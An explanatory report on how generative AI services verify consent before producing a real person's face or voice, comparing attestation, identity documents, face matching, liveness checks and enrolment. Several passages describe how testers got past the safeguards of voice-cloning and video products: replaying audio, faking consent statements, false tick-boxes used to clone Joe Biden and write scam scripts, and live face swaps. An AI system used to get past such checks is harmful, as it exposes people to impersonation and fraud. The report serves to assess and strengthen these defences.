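# Verifying consent before generating a real person's likeness

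## What a consent check has to establish

Generative AI services can produce images, video and speech in which a real person appears to do or say things they never did. A person's likeness is their recognisable face, body or voice, whether recorded or generated by a model. A consent check is any step a service takes, before generating a likeness, to find out whether the person agreed. Existing checks range from a tick-box to a recorded session on camera, and they prove very different things.

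Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague, types a script, and asks a service for a video of her speaking it. The user is the requester, and the colleague is the subject, the real person whose likeness the service would generate. Often the requester and the subject are the same person, and a consent check has to let those requests through. The video is technically easy to make. *AudioLift* (2026) describes a method that builds a talking head from a single portrait and an audio track. Its ethics statement warns of impersonation and fabricated speech and urges users to get permission, but the method works equally well without permission.

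### How a likeness gets into an output

The photograph is one of four ways to produce a likeness. The requester could instead type the person's name into the prompt. This works if the model was trained on many captioned pictures of the person, as with film stars. It mostly fails for the colleague, whose name would produce a picture of a stranger.

With a reference photo or video, a service can generate the likeness of anyone who has ever been on camera. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a Google image model that accepts up to fourteen reference images and a downloadable Alibaba model that accepts up to ten. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the avatar company HeyGen, describes a system that uses a clip of a few seconds to several minutes to copy a person's face, talking rhythm and habitual expressions. The same system can clone a voice from a sample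 as short as ten seconds. A voice sample is a separate way to copy someone, since a service can generate speech without a picture.

The remaining route is an adapter, a small add-on file (usually a LoRA) that lets a model depict a specific person. Someone trains it once on a set of pictures, and then anyone who has the file can use it with any prompt. *Avatar V* needs no such training for each new person, so a reference clip can replace the adapter for talking videos.

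Each route gives the service something different to inspect. A name is text, which a filter can read. A photograph contains a face that software can compare with another face. An adapter is a file of numbers with no visible face, so a service that accepts adapters would have to examine the pictures generated with them. A request can also combine routes. If the requester adds one of the colleague's voicemails, the service has to clear both a face and a voice, and her consent to one does not cover the other. OpenAI handled the routes separately when it launched its video model in September 2025. According to its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), it did not offer text-to-video of public figures, restricted uploads of videos and of images showing photorealistic people, and blocked real people other than users who had opted in.

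### Four questions, in order

A complete check on the colleague's video has to answer these:

1. Does the request depict a real person?
2. Which person?
3. Is that person the one who is agreeing?
4. Does the agreement cover this output?

Software can easily find a face in the photograph, but the face might belong to a generated character rather than a real person. Some services have gone no further than detecting a face. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) quotes an old OpenAI rule for its DALL-E image generator that prohibited uploads of all realistic faces, including the user's own and those of people who had consented. The rule would have blocked both the colleague's video and one she wanted to make of herself.

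The service needs to know whether the person who agrees is the person in the photograph, which it can check by comparing two faces. It can often do this without knowing the colleague's name. Knowing that the face is real doesn't identify her, and the service has no particular reason to believe a name the requester supplies. It could search a gallery, a stored set of known faces, but she is probably not in one.

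The question of who is agreeing causes the most confusion, because services already run several procedures that seem to answer it. The weakest is attestation, the requester's statement that the subject has consented, which the service does not test. Authentication and identity proofing are stronger, but they check other things. In *Digital Identity Guidelines*, a volume from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues (2025) define authentication as proving control of the credentials tied to an account, such as a password or security key, and identity proofing as collecting and checking evidence that a person is who they claim to be.

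Suppose the requester ticks the box, logs in with a security key, and submits a genuine passport with a matching selfie. The service then has strong evidence of his legal name, but no evidence that the colleague in the photograph consents. Having to identify himself may deter him, and the record will help investigators if he misuses the video.

A face match shows that a person was in front of the camera, but not that she intended to give consent. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in its volume on logging in, requires a deliberate act, such as tapping a button, to show intent, because a phone's front camera can capture the owner's face while she is doing something else. Temoshok and colleagues also require identity services to obtain explicit informed consent before using biometrics and to keep a record of it. Consent to a face scan does not cover a synthetic video, so a service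 that collects it at sign-up still needs separate consent to generate one.

X, the social network, and xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they had no process for obtaining consent from the people depicted in deepfakes, and that users were primarily responsible for what they generated. The Office rejected this argument in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It found that the companies had to ensure valid consent existed because they had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. The companies disagreed with the conclusions. The finding concerns sexualized deepfakes under Canadian law, and it is less clear how far the reasoning would apply to a harmless office video.

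Finally, the check has to establish that the person's consent covers the requested output. Suppose the colleague agreed to a clip welcoming new staff, but the script in the request has her announce her resignation. Her consent to the first video does not cover the second, even though both use the same photograph of her. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the example of a voice actor who permits the use of recordings for audiobook narration, when the same model could make the voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. They also cite the European Union's data protection law, which requires consent to be specific and informed and to cover each purpose separately. The Canadian regulator reasoned similarly that someone who posts a holiday picture for friends would not reasonably expect a stranger to turn it into a sexualized deepfake.

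Some researchers want to attach the terms of consent to the likeness. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues for finer-grained permission so that creators can keep control over their likeness and style. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes a registry in which a person deposits a protected numerical description of their face and the terms on which others may reuse it. A service could then check whether an image falls within a set distance of the registered face without seeing the description. This would link a person's identity to what they allowed. A face comparison cannot determine whether a given script falls within the terms, so somebody would still have to judge that.

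### Comparing two faces

A service checks whether the person agreeing is the person in the photograph by making a one-to-one comparison of their faces. Software locates the face in the uploaded picture, and a neural network turns it into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Developers train the network so that embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The software also captures an image of the person agreeing, processes it the same way, and computes a similarity score between the two embeddings, such as the cosine of the angle between them. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the service treats the two faces as the same person's.

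The score is not a probability. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) stresses this, and notes that each developer picks its own scale, so that one algorithm may score from 0 to 1 and another from 300 to 10,000. A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a match. To learn what a threshold is worth, a tester has to run many pairs of photographs and count the errors:

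- The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of pairs showing one person that score below it.

For the false match rate, NIST pairs people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since telling a young woman from an old man is too easy a test. Here are invented results for 1,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs:

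| Threshold | Same-person pairs below it | False non-match rate | Different-person pairs at or above it | False match rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.5% | 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 2% | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.70 | 80 | 8% | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |

Raising the threshold can only turn acceptances into refusals. This refuses more impostors but also refuses the right person more often, so the false acceptance rate falls as the false rejection rate rises. Suppose the colleague's photograph is four years old and her live image scores 0.64 against it, while her sister, who looks a lot like her, scores 0.66. Any threshold low enough to admit the colleague also admits her sister. Only a better algorithm or photograph would distinguish them.

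Suppose a service makes 10,000 comparisons a day, 9,900 of them with the right person and 100 with an impostor showing their own face. At a threshold of 0.60, it wrongly refuses 198 people a day and admits an impostor about once in 100 days. At 0.50, it wrongly refuses about 50 people a day and admits an impostor about every five days. NIST observes that operators usually favour a low false match rate, because a person wrongly refused can often try again. For logging in, it requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate under 5%. For identity proofing, Temoshok and colleagues set the same false match rate but allow only 1 false non-match in 100. The middle row of the table would meet the login standard but not the proofing standard.

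Real algorithms do far better than the invented one on good photographs, but much less well on poor ones. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a vendor's summary of NIST's continuing tests as of October 2026, gives the median across developers. The median algorithm missed 0.78% of genuine pairs when comparing visa photographs with border-crossing photographs, at a false match rate of one in a million. It missed 13.17% when comparing border photographs with pictures from unattended kiosks, where many faces are tilted down or partly out of frame, even at a looser false match rate of one in 100,000. The best algorithm in the kiosk test missed 3.34%. A snapshot of a colleague at an office party is probably more like a kiosk picture than a visa photograph, so a service that wants few wrongful refusals may have to ask for a better picture.

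A larger problem with treating these figures as a measure of security is that the false match rate only describes impostors who make no effort. If the requester holds the colleague's photograph up to the camera, the score will be very high whatever the threshold, because the face is hers. NIST's reasons for limiting the use of biometrics include that the rate does not account for active impersonation and that faces are not secrets, since anyone can take a picture or find one online. Matching therefore needs a liveness check, which tests whether the camera or microphone is capturing a live person rather than a recording or synthetic image. An attacker can try to beat this check with a presentation attack, which shows or plays a fake to the real device, or an injection attack, which feeds fake video or audio into the software in place of the device's signal.

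### The approaches and the criteria

Services and platforms have tried five approaches. One is attestation, in which the requester declares that the person depicted has agreed, and the service proceeds. This costs almost nothing and leaves a record for any later dispute.

A service can also require identity documents, usually from the requester. These make him traceable, but they help establish the colleague's consent only if the service matches a document to her face and also asks her whether she consents.

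Enrolment is a session in which the subject records her own face or voice so that a service may generate her likeness. This approach comes closest to asking her directly. OpenAI's opt-in feature for Sora 2 is one example.

A service can refuse to depict public figures without anyone's cooperation by blocking well-known names or faces, regardless of who is asking. This doesn't protect the colleague, because she isn't on the blocklist.

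Detection and removal start after publication, when a platform searches uploads for the face or voice of someone who has registered (likeness detection) or acts on a complaint. By then, other people may have copied the video.

Several criteria help in comparing these approaches. Resistance to spoofing is how much effort a dishonest requester needs to get past the check when he already has the colleague's photograph and perhaps her voice. Coverage of ordinary people is whether the approach protects someone who is not famous and has never heard of the service. The burden on honest users includes the time they spend, the documents and biometric data they hand over, and the wrongful refusals they face, which the false non-match rate measures.

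The fourth criterion is the effect a check has when alternatives without checks exist. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's service, and Wu and colleagues note that such models operate outside hosted moderation. The Alibaba model that takes ten reference images is one of them. If the service refuses the colleague's video and the requester makes it at home that evening, the refusal has delayed him and perhaps lowered the video's quality. How much a check prevents therefore depends on how many requesters give up when they encounter it, which is much harder to count than refusals.

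## Declarations of consent and identity documents

The simplest consent check is attestation, usually a tick-box beside a statement that the requester has permission. Its value depends on what the requester declares and what the service later does with the declaration.

Declaring "I have the right to upload this file" is different from declaring "the person in this file has agreed." If the requester took the colleague's portrait himself, he probably owns the copyright and can truthfully declare a right to upload it, though he never asked her about a video. Even a declaration that "she has agreed" doesn't specify what she agreed to.

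An attestation is still useful. A careless requester learns from it that he needs permission, and presumably some people then stop and ask. The service can also close an account over a false declaration, which breaks the terms whether or not the video did any harm. If the service stores the exact wording, the time, the account and the uploaded file, the colleague can later show that the requester knew he needed permission. But a requester who is willing to lie gets through every time, because a tick-box works like a check set to its loosest threshold and accepts everyone who ticks it, honest or not.

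Companies also use attestations to shift liability to the user. An attestation may do this between the service and the requester, who accepted the terms, but the person depicted never agreed to them. Canada's privacy commissioner rejected a similar argument when X and xAI made it about Grok.

### Six voice-cloning products

In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested how far Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify relied on declarations of consent to voice cloning. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six fail to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each product, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Someone who found a stranger's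 voice on TikTok or YouTube would be in roughly the same position.

| Product | Name and email enough to open an account? | Step before cloning | Way past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | No | Tick-box or similar declaration | Make the declaration |
| Speechify | Yes | Tick-box or similar declaration | Make the declaration |
| PlayHT | Yes | Tick-box or similar declaration | Make the declaration |
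| Lovo | Yes | Tick-box or similar declaration | Make the declaration |
| Resemble AI | No | Audio recorded in real time | Play a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Yes | Spoken consent statement | Fake the statement with another cloning service |

The sign-up column comes from an article by Thomas Claburn in The Register. It lists Descript among the companies that asked for the least at sign-up, although Descript had the strongest consent step.

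Resemble AI refused uploaded files and required a live recording. NBC Miami reported that the researchers got around this by playing the employee's audio from a computer. The requirement ensured that a microphone was picking up sound at that moment, but not that a person was speaking into it.

Descript required the would-be cloner to record a specific consent statement, which existing audio of the employee was unlikely to contain. NBC Miami called the safeguard somewhat effective because the statement is hard to falsify except by cloning the voice with another service, while IT Brew reported that the researchers considered it easy to bypass. Both descriptions seem fair. A forger needs a second tool, but four products in the same test would clone a voice if the user ticked a box, so Descript's protection depended partly on its competitors' safeguards.

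The test used one employee's voice and six products, so it can show that a bypass exists but not how often people use it. This limitation matters little for the tick-boxes, which are designed to accept the requester's word.

Consumer Reports asked the companies to add a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent, and argued that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law. Grace Gedye, who wrote the assessment, pointed to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in the US, and to similar state laws. Gedye told Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but she thought it was still worth pushing American companies to do better.

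Speechify did not answer the organisation's questions, according to a later complaint against the company. By the time of that complaint, Speechify also asked people cloning a voice to read a script aloud. The 2025 test had found only a declaration, so the company may have added the script after the test.

### The complaint against Speechify

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (27 July 2026) is addressed to the FTC and the state attorneys general. Students at the University of California, Los Angeles prepared it with the Federation, a consumer advocacy group. They opened accounts on Speechify's ordinary reading app and on Speechify Studio, the company's voiceover product, and tried to misuse both.

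Studio makes a clone from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. It prompted the testers to read a set script, tick a box declaring that they had the right to upload the voice, and type a name. They played a recording that did not match the script, and Studio accepted it. A user could also skip the reading by uploading a file. The name field accepted anything, including the name of the person whose voice the user was cloning, and a user could enter a different name for each clone. Names collected this way give a service little evidence of who its users are.

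The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure, Joe Biden. They used one of Biden's speeches to reproduce the message that fraudsters had sent by robocall to New Hampshire voters in 2024. They also generated known scam scripts, including a grandchild begging for bail money and a boss who needs gift cards bought at once, and reported no warning or refusal. Users also had to tick a statement that the voice was not a celebrity's or politician's, but the testers were able to clone Biden's voice by ticking it falsely.

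The Consumer Federation of America probably overstates the case when it says users can do all this without leaving a trail to a real person because an account needs only an email address. Studio offers cloning only on paid plans, which start at $19 a month, and the complaint alleges that Speechify always bills for a full year, which would be about $228. Investigators can usually trace a payment like that to someone, unless the card is stolen.

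The complaint makes both a deception claim and an unfairness claim under Section 5. The deception claim is that a tick-box and a script prompt lead customers to believe Speechify is preventing unauthorised cloning, when neither step prevents it. On this view, a useless check can carry more legal risk than no check, because it amounts to a false statement about the product. But the person harmed by a clone has usually never seen the prompt, so the unfairness claim fits the victim better. It requires a substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh, and someone who has never used Speechify cannot stop a stranger from uploading their voice. The complaint adds that better checks, such as live confirmation from the voice's owner, are available at reasonable cost.

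Speechify's likely defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The Consumer Federation of America argues that the user supplies only a short clip and some text, while Speechify's model generates new speech, so the company is at least partly its creator. It relies on a 2008 ruling against Roommates.com, in which a court denied protection because the site's menus required users to state discriminatory preferences. Speechify could answer that its users choose the voice and the words, and that these choices make a clip fraudulent. The case may depend on whether building a general cloning tool with weak checks counts as a material contribution to the fraud.

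The complaint asks officials to investigate, so its claims remain allegations. It is unclear whether any of the recipients has opened a case.

### Photographs of other people

Like voice-cloning companies, OpenAI took the requester's word. It had launched Sora 2 with a restriction on uploaded images of photorealistic people, but its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, announced that the company was enabling videos made from photos of family and friends. Before uploading, users had to attest that they had both consent from the people featured and the rights to the image.

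Besides requiring the attestation, OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to videos of people who had enrolled themselves through its characters feature (formerly cameos). The rules were stricter still for pictures of children and young-looking people. The videos carried watermarks when shared, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora. In effect, the company accepted weaker evidence of consent and tried to limit what someone could do with a false attestation. This approach would probably stop a humiliating video of the colleague more reliably than a bland one in which she announces her resignation.

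She would also have had less control than someone who enrolled. People with characters could see every video that included them, even other users' drafts, and could delete videos or revoke access. OpenAI describes no equivalent for a person who appears only in a photo someone else uploaded, and she might never learn that the video existed. The Sora product closed on 26 April 2026, about five weeks after the announcement, so there was little time to gather evidence on whether the policy worked.

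Google took a similar step in Vids, its video editor for office users. On 2 November 2026 it announced that users could create an avatar, a synthetic presenter who speaks a script, from a single photo. According to Mehta (2026), in *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier*, the user chooses to design a custom avatar and uploads an image, which the tool processes and enhances. The avatar speaks in one of Google's existing voices, so this method copies the person's face but not their voice. The Japanese technology site HelenTech (2026) adds, in *Google Vids、アップロードした画像からカスタムアバターを作成可能に*, that the picture can come from the user's computer, Google Drive or Google Photos, and that workplace administrators have no setting for the feature.

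Neither description includes a declaration of consent or a comparison between the photo and the account holder, though the upload screen might contain one that both writers left out. As of April 2026, Google stated on its help page for Vids avatars that the avatars "are not real people" and referred users to its general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. That page dates from before photo uploads, when users picked from preset characters, and its description does not fit an avatar made from the colleague's staff photograph. If only the general policy applies, the uploader makes an even weaker promise than he would by ticking a box, since he accepts the rule without having to say anything about the colleague.

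Google asks for much more when users make a personal avatar, which copies both face and voice. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* requires the account owner to complete the recording. Google (2026) describes a verification process, limits the feature to adults, excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and lets administrators disable it. *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* (McNeal, 2026) reports that the avatar must show the account holder. Vids users can instead upload a photo, apparently without this check on whose face is used, so a requester who wants the colleague's face would choose that route and accept a stock voice.

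### Checking an identity document

A service can ask for a passport or driving licence instead of relying on the requester's word. In a remote check, software usually captures the document, looks for signs that it is genuine, and compares its portrait with a new picture of the person presenting it.

During capture, a phone photographs the document and software reads the printed text. On a passport, the software also reads the machine-readable zone, two lines of letters and digits at the bottom of the photo page. Glare, blur or a cropped corner can make capture fail before any fraud check.

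That zone contains check digits, which allow a simple test of consistency. To compute one, the software multiplies the digits of a field by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adds the results, and keeps the last digit of the sum. A birth date of 27 July 1952 appears as 520727:

5×7 + 2×3 + 0×1 + 7×7 + 2×3 + 7×1 = 103, so the check digit is 3.

If a forger changes the year to 1962, the sum becomes 110 and the check digit should be 0. The check catches a forger who leaves the 3 in place, but the formula is public, so a careful forger corrects that digit and another that covers several fields together. Software can also check the fonts and layout, or look for holograms that change as the user tilts the document. These features are harder to copy on a physical card than in a picture of one, so any check that receives only pictures is easier to fool.

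The chip in a modern passport gives much stronger evidence. It stores the holder's details and portrait with a digital signature from the issuing country. A phone can read the chip at close range, and software can verify the signature with the country's public key. If someone alters the name or swaps the portrait, the signature no longer matches the data. An exact copy of the data would still have a valid signature, so many chips also hold a secret key that never leaves the chip. The phone sends the chip a random number, and only the original chip can produce the right response.

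Someone other than the holder may present a genuine passport, so the last stage compares the document's portrait with a selfie, using embeddings and a threshold as before. The comparison depends on the quality of the portrait. A chip supplies a clean digital image, whereas a photographed licence supplies a small printed one, perhaps behind a hologram, and either may be years old. The selfie also needs a liveness check.

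### Signed credentials from a phone

A digital wallet or mobile driving licence removes the need to photograph anything. The issuing authority places a signed version of the document on the holder's phone. The phone passes the signed data to the service, which checks the signature much as it would for a passport chip.

The main advantage is that the holder can reveal one field without the others. In the international standard for mobile driving licences, ISO/IEC 18013-5, the issuer combines each field with its own random number, computes a hash (a short fingerprint from which nobody can work back to the input), and signs the list of hashes. When the colleague needs to prove her birth date, her phone sends the date, its random number and the signed list. The service recomputes that one hash and checks that it is on the list, without learning anything about her address. If there were no random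 numbers, a service could work out a birth date that the holder hadn't revealed, because a century contains only about 36,500 possible dates and a computer could hash every one to see which matches.

The phone also signs a fresh challenge with a key stored on the device, so a credential copied to another device won't work. This shows that the right phone is present and, if the wallet asks for a fingerprint or PIN, that someone unlocked it. A partner who knows the colleague's PIN could still pass this check. To guard against that, a service could also request the signed portrait and compare it with a live face.

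Digital identity wallets are spreading unevenly. A 2024 EU regulation requires member states to offer one to their citizens, while US states decide for themselves whether to issue mobile driving licences. For now, a service with users in many countries would also have to accept photographed documents, and a forger would choose the weaker method.

### Traceability and the named subject

An identity check can make the requester traceable because it links a false declaration of consent to a verified name. This probably deters more people than a tick-box, particularly people who know the victim and have a job or reputation to lose. It deters much less if the requester uses a stolen identity, pays someone else to open the account, or lives where nobody will pursue them. The requester can also be traced only after the video is made, and only if the victim discovers it and can tell which service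 made it.

The other use of an identity document is to show that the person enrolling is who she says she is, which matters when a service attaches a name to a likeness. If users can search for "Jane Smith" and request a video of her, an impostor might enrol under that name. Checking a document and selfie would stop most such attempts, and platforms that offer likeness detection have a similar reason to check identity before they let anyone claim a face. But people can share a name, so even after checking a genuine passport for a Jane Smith, the service still has to work out whether she is the one the requester has in mind.

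When the requester has uploaded a photograph, the service can compare her live face with it directly, so her name adds little. Using a passport as an intermediate step adds another portrait to the comparison and another chance of error. The passport can still establish her age or give the service a legal name for its records.

Neither use establishes that the colleague agreed to the video. Even if the passport is genuine and her live face matches both its portrait and the uploaded photograph, she may have believed she was opening an account, and the check doesn't involve the script. A wallet could be designed to display the script and have her sign it. That would come much closer to consent to a particular output, but only because the service had shown her the output and asked for her agreement, since proof of identity would only establish who signed.

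### Standards, failures and costs

NIST's guidelines define three levels of identity proofing. The highest requires a trained agent to meet the person on site and collect a biometric. A company that checks a document and a selfie would normally aim for the middle level, which allows remote proofing. The guidelines are written for US government services, so they do not oblige a company that sells avatars to comply.

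Face comparison can meet the guidelines' error limits when the pictures are good. A selfie taken at home is probably harder to match than a visa photograph and easier to match than a picture from an unattended kiosk, depending on the light and the age of the document.

Those limits cover only the last stage, and failures at earlier stages add to the total. Suppose that 3% of honest users fail at capture, 2% of the rest fail the authenticity check, and 1% of those remaining fail the face comparison. These figures are invented but not extreme. The share who get through is 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 94.1%, so about 59 of every 1,000 honest users fail on their first attempt. Many will succeed on a second try with better lighting, but someone whose licence the software does not recognise will fail every time.

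Some people have no usable identity document. They may never have had a passport or licence, or theirs may have expired or show a former name or appearance. NIST's guidelines let another person vouch for such applicants and let trained staff make the decision. That costs far more than an automated check, and a service selling clips for a few dollars has little incentive to pay for it. If documents become the only accepted proof of consent, a person without them cannot authorise a video of her own face, although a dishonest requester can still have one made by a service that only asks users to tick a box declaring consent.

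How much an identity check intrudes on privacy depends on its purpose. To confirm that the colleague is an adult and that her face matches, the service could check a signed portrait and an age field, then delete both. To make requesters traceable, it has to keep names, or pay a contractor to keep them, for as long as a victim might need to complain. A stored collection of passports and face scans is valuable to thieves, and the colleague can't change her face after a breach. The scans would also be good source material for the likenesses that the check was supposed to prevent.

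## Enrolling a person's face before generation

Enrolment requires the colleague to take part herself. She sits in front of a phone and follows prompts, and the service uses the recording to make or approve later videos. OpenAI's and Google's versions generate videos from the recording, whereas ByteDance's uses a live session to decide which uploaded pictures to accept.

### Sora's cameos

OpenAI introduced enrolment with the Sora app in September 2025, calling the result a cameo and later a character. Users made one by recording a short video with audio, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets*. They followed instructions to turn their head and read out a few numbers. OpenAI then had a reusable copy of the person's face and voice, which could appear in any video whose prompt tagged it.

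OpenAI marked Sora's arrival in new Asian markets with clips in which the cameo of its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke the local languages. The cameo was made from a short recording.

OpenAI blocked other real people at launch, so the recording was almost the only way to get a private person's face into a video. The company also did not need to compare two faces, because the face in the video came from the recording. Unless someone had faked the session, the person recorded was the person in the video. Public figures could appear on the same terms as anyone else, according to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025). This arrangement weakened in March 2026, when the company began accepting photos of other people on the requester's word.

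eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* reports that from October 2025 users could also make characters from uploaded clips, but only clips of objects and animals. To enforce that limit, software had to distinguish pets and toys from people. A clip of a lifelike doll, or of a framed portrait on a shelf, would presumably be hard to classify.

The content filters still applied after a person enrolled. OpenAI tested the filters with prompts written to defeat them, and reported that they blocked 98.4% of unsafe sexual content that used a likeness and about 96% of such content that didn't. They also wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless videos in the likeness category. The test didn't measure how often ordinary users got unsafe content through.

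### Why the numbers are random

Suppose the requester has a video of the colleague giving a talk. If a service only checks for a moving face and a voice, he can play the video to the camera. A random challenge stops this because the service chooses the numbers when the session starts, and the colleague did not say them in her talk.

A recording of an earlier enrolment session is little use to an impostor if the service asks for new random digits each time. Six digits can form a million sequences, so an old recording has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the right one. With three digits the chance is 1 in 1,000, so someone who could try 1,000 times, with new digits each time, would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. Adding three random head movements, each in one of four directions, multiplies the number of possible sequences by 64.

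This arithmetic applies only to an attacker who replays a whole recording. If he has clips of the colleague saying each of the ten digits, he can splice together any sequence, however long. A short time limit makes splicing harder, as does checking that the lips match the sound and that the head moves without jumps.

A live face swap is a bigger problem. The attacker reads the numbers and turns his own head while software replaces his face with the victim's, so the video responds to the prompts in real time, as a genuine one would. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported getting past Sora's check within a day of the launch.

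The service also has to check the answer, which Speechify failed to do with its script. A well-designed service generates the numbers on its own servers, accepts them only once and within a short time, and rejects wrong ones. OpenAI did not publish how strictly it did this.

Reading out "four, nine, two" doesn't express agreement to anything. The evidence that the colleague knew what she was recording comes from the screens before and after the session, which she may have tapped through without reading. A spoken sentence that names the service and the purpose would be better evidence, but if the sentence is always the same, an attacker can reuse a recording of it. A service could ask for both the sentence and a random number.

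### Google's avatars

Google lets people enrol in Gemini, its AI assistant, in Flow, its video-making tool, and in YouTube and Vids. For someone at a computer, Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* sets out these steps:

1. The user signs in, chooses to add an avatar, and sees a QR code.
2. The user scans the code with a phone or tablet, allows access to its camera and microphone, and records face and voice there.
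3. The user returns to the computer and accepts the avatar or retakes it.

In June 2026, a reporter went through the recording process for Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone*. Gemini asked the reporter to move their head slowly from side to side and read random numbers aloud. The reporter thought these steps let the system map the face and voice, but they probably also test for a live person. Turning the head gives the model side views for the avatar, and reading aloud gives it speech to copy. Google also tells users to keep other voices out of the recording and other faces, including pictures of faces, out of the background.

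The rules on who can enrol are similar across the products. Like Vids, Gemini limits avatars to adults and excludes most of Europe. It also requires a personal Google account and works only in English. YouTube requires an adult who owns the channel. Its feature is available worldwide except in Europe, according to PhoneArena's *YouTube just eliminated the need to ever film yourself*. Google's help pages give no reason for the exclusions, but European law on biometric data is a plausible one. The pages acknowledge that some jurisdictions may treat the recordings as biometric data, and European law sets strict conditions on using such data.

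Google stores the recordings from Gemini and Flow in the user's Google account, and YouTube keeps its own separately, so deleting one set leaves the other in place. Each expires after three years without use. Deleting a recording prevents new videos but does not remove those already published. Google promises not to train its generative models on the recordings, except to address abuse or harm.

On YouTube, only an avatar's owner can use it to make original videos, but other people can remix a published Short, YouTube's short video format, unless the Short's owner opts out. PPC Land reported in May 2026 that people remixing a Short could transform up to 10 seconds of it using a text prompt or up to three reference photos. Someone who enrolled to make one clip may therefore have to change a separate setting to stop others from altering it.

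*Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (Luk, 2026) describes the process simply as uploading a selfie and a short voice recording. It's not obvious how Google enforces its rule that the avatar must show the account holder, since it would need to know what that person looks like. According to its help page, Google may use the recordings, sometimes with human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission, but does not use them to identify anyone. The page doesn't mention comparing them with a passport or an earlier photograph, so Google seems to rely largely on users to follow the rule.

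Suppose the requester hands the colleague his phone at lunch and tells her it's for a joke video. She turns her head and reads the numbers. She should pass a liveness check, because she is a real person in front of the camera. But the avatar belongs to his account, so he decides what it says, and she can't delete it herself. Google's promise that users control their own avatars would protect his control of the avatar, even though the face is hers. A Sora cameo recorded on someone else's account would have had the same weakness.

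### The photograph that produced a voice

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, adopted enrolment after an embarrassing demonstration of its video model, Seedance 2.0. The company opened testing of the model in its Jimeng app in February 2026. Two days later Pan Tianhong, founder of the technology outlet Media Storm, posted the demonstration. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that the tool recreated his voice, his office and a view of him from behind using a single photo of him. TechNode reported that the voice was nearly identical to his own, though he had supplied no voice sample.

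Seedance generates picture and sound together, so a reference photo can influence both. A face gives rough clues to a person's age and sex, but it doesn't show their accent or the layout of their office. The most likely explanation is that ByteDance trained the model on some of Pan's many published videos, and the photo led it to reproduce what it had learned about him. If so, the danger is greatest for people with a lot of video online. The model would probably invent a voice for the colleague. This was one person's demonstration, and neither outlet reported the same test on people who rarely appear on video.

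A check that looks only at uploads would miss the voice in this incident, because the model generated it. To prevent this, a service could compare the generated speech with known voices, or use a stock voice unless the subject has enrolled her own.

TechNode quotes the operators of ByteDance's Jimeng app as saying that they would stop accepting photos or videos resembling real people as references. Jimeng and Doubao, another ByteDance app, also began requiring users to record their own image and voice before creating a digital avatar. For the official launch later that week, Sixth Tone describes a narrower rule that blocked direct uploads of celebrity faces and required users to verify their identity before generating their own likeness. The two reports may describe different stages of a policy that changed within days.

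### Seedance's verified route

ByteDance later reopened Seedance to real people who pass a liveness check. ComfyUI's *Seedance 2.0 Real Human* documents the process for users of ComfyUI, a program in which people build image and video workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. It works like this:

1. The requester uploads a portrait, and ByteDance returns a verification link.
2. Someone opens the link on a phone or in a browser and completes a liveness check, which takes less than a minute.
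3. ByteDance activates the portrait and issues two codes. The Asset ID stands for that picture, and the Group ID stands for the verified person.
4. To use another photo or video of the same person, the requester uploads it with the Group ID. ByteDance compares the face with the original verification and, if they match, activates the new file without another liveness check.

ByteDance presumably compares the portrait with the live face in step 2, though ComfyUI does not state this. Otherwise, the requester could upload the colleague's portrait and pass the check with his own face.

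This route suits honest users well because they can use a good photograph instead of a selfie and add new ones without repeating the session. It may also let the colleague verify herself on her own phone while he does the editing, since ComfyUI doesn't mention that the person who opens the link must be the account holder.

The same convenience helps a dishonest requester. He could send her the link and claim that it's for a new staff badge. If she completes the one-minute verification, he gets a Group ID that will activate other pictures of her, including ones she has never seen. She could avoid this only if the verification page told her clearly what she was authorising.

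Another weakness is that ComfyUI describes comparing only faces, although a request can combine up to nine images, three videos and three audio clips. As far as its documentation shows, a requester could verify his own face and attach a recording of someone else's voice.

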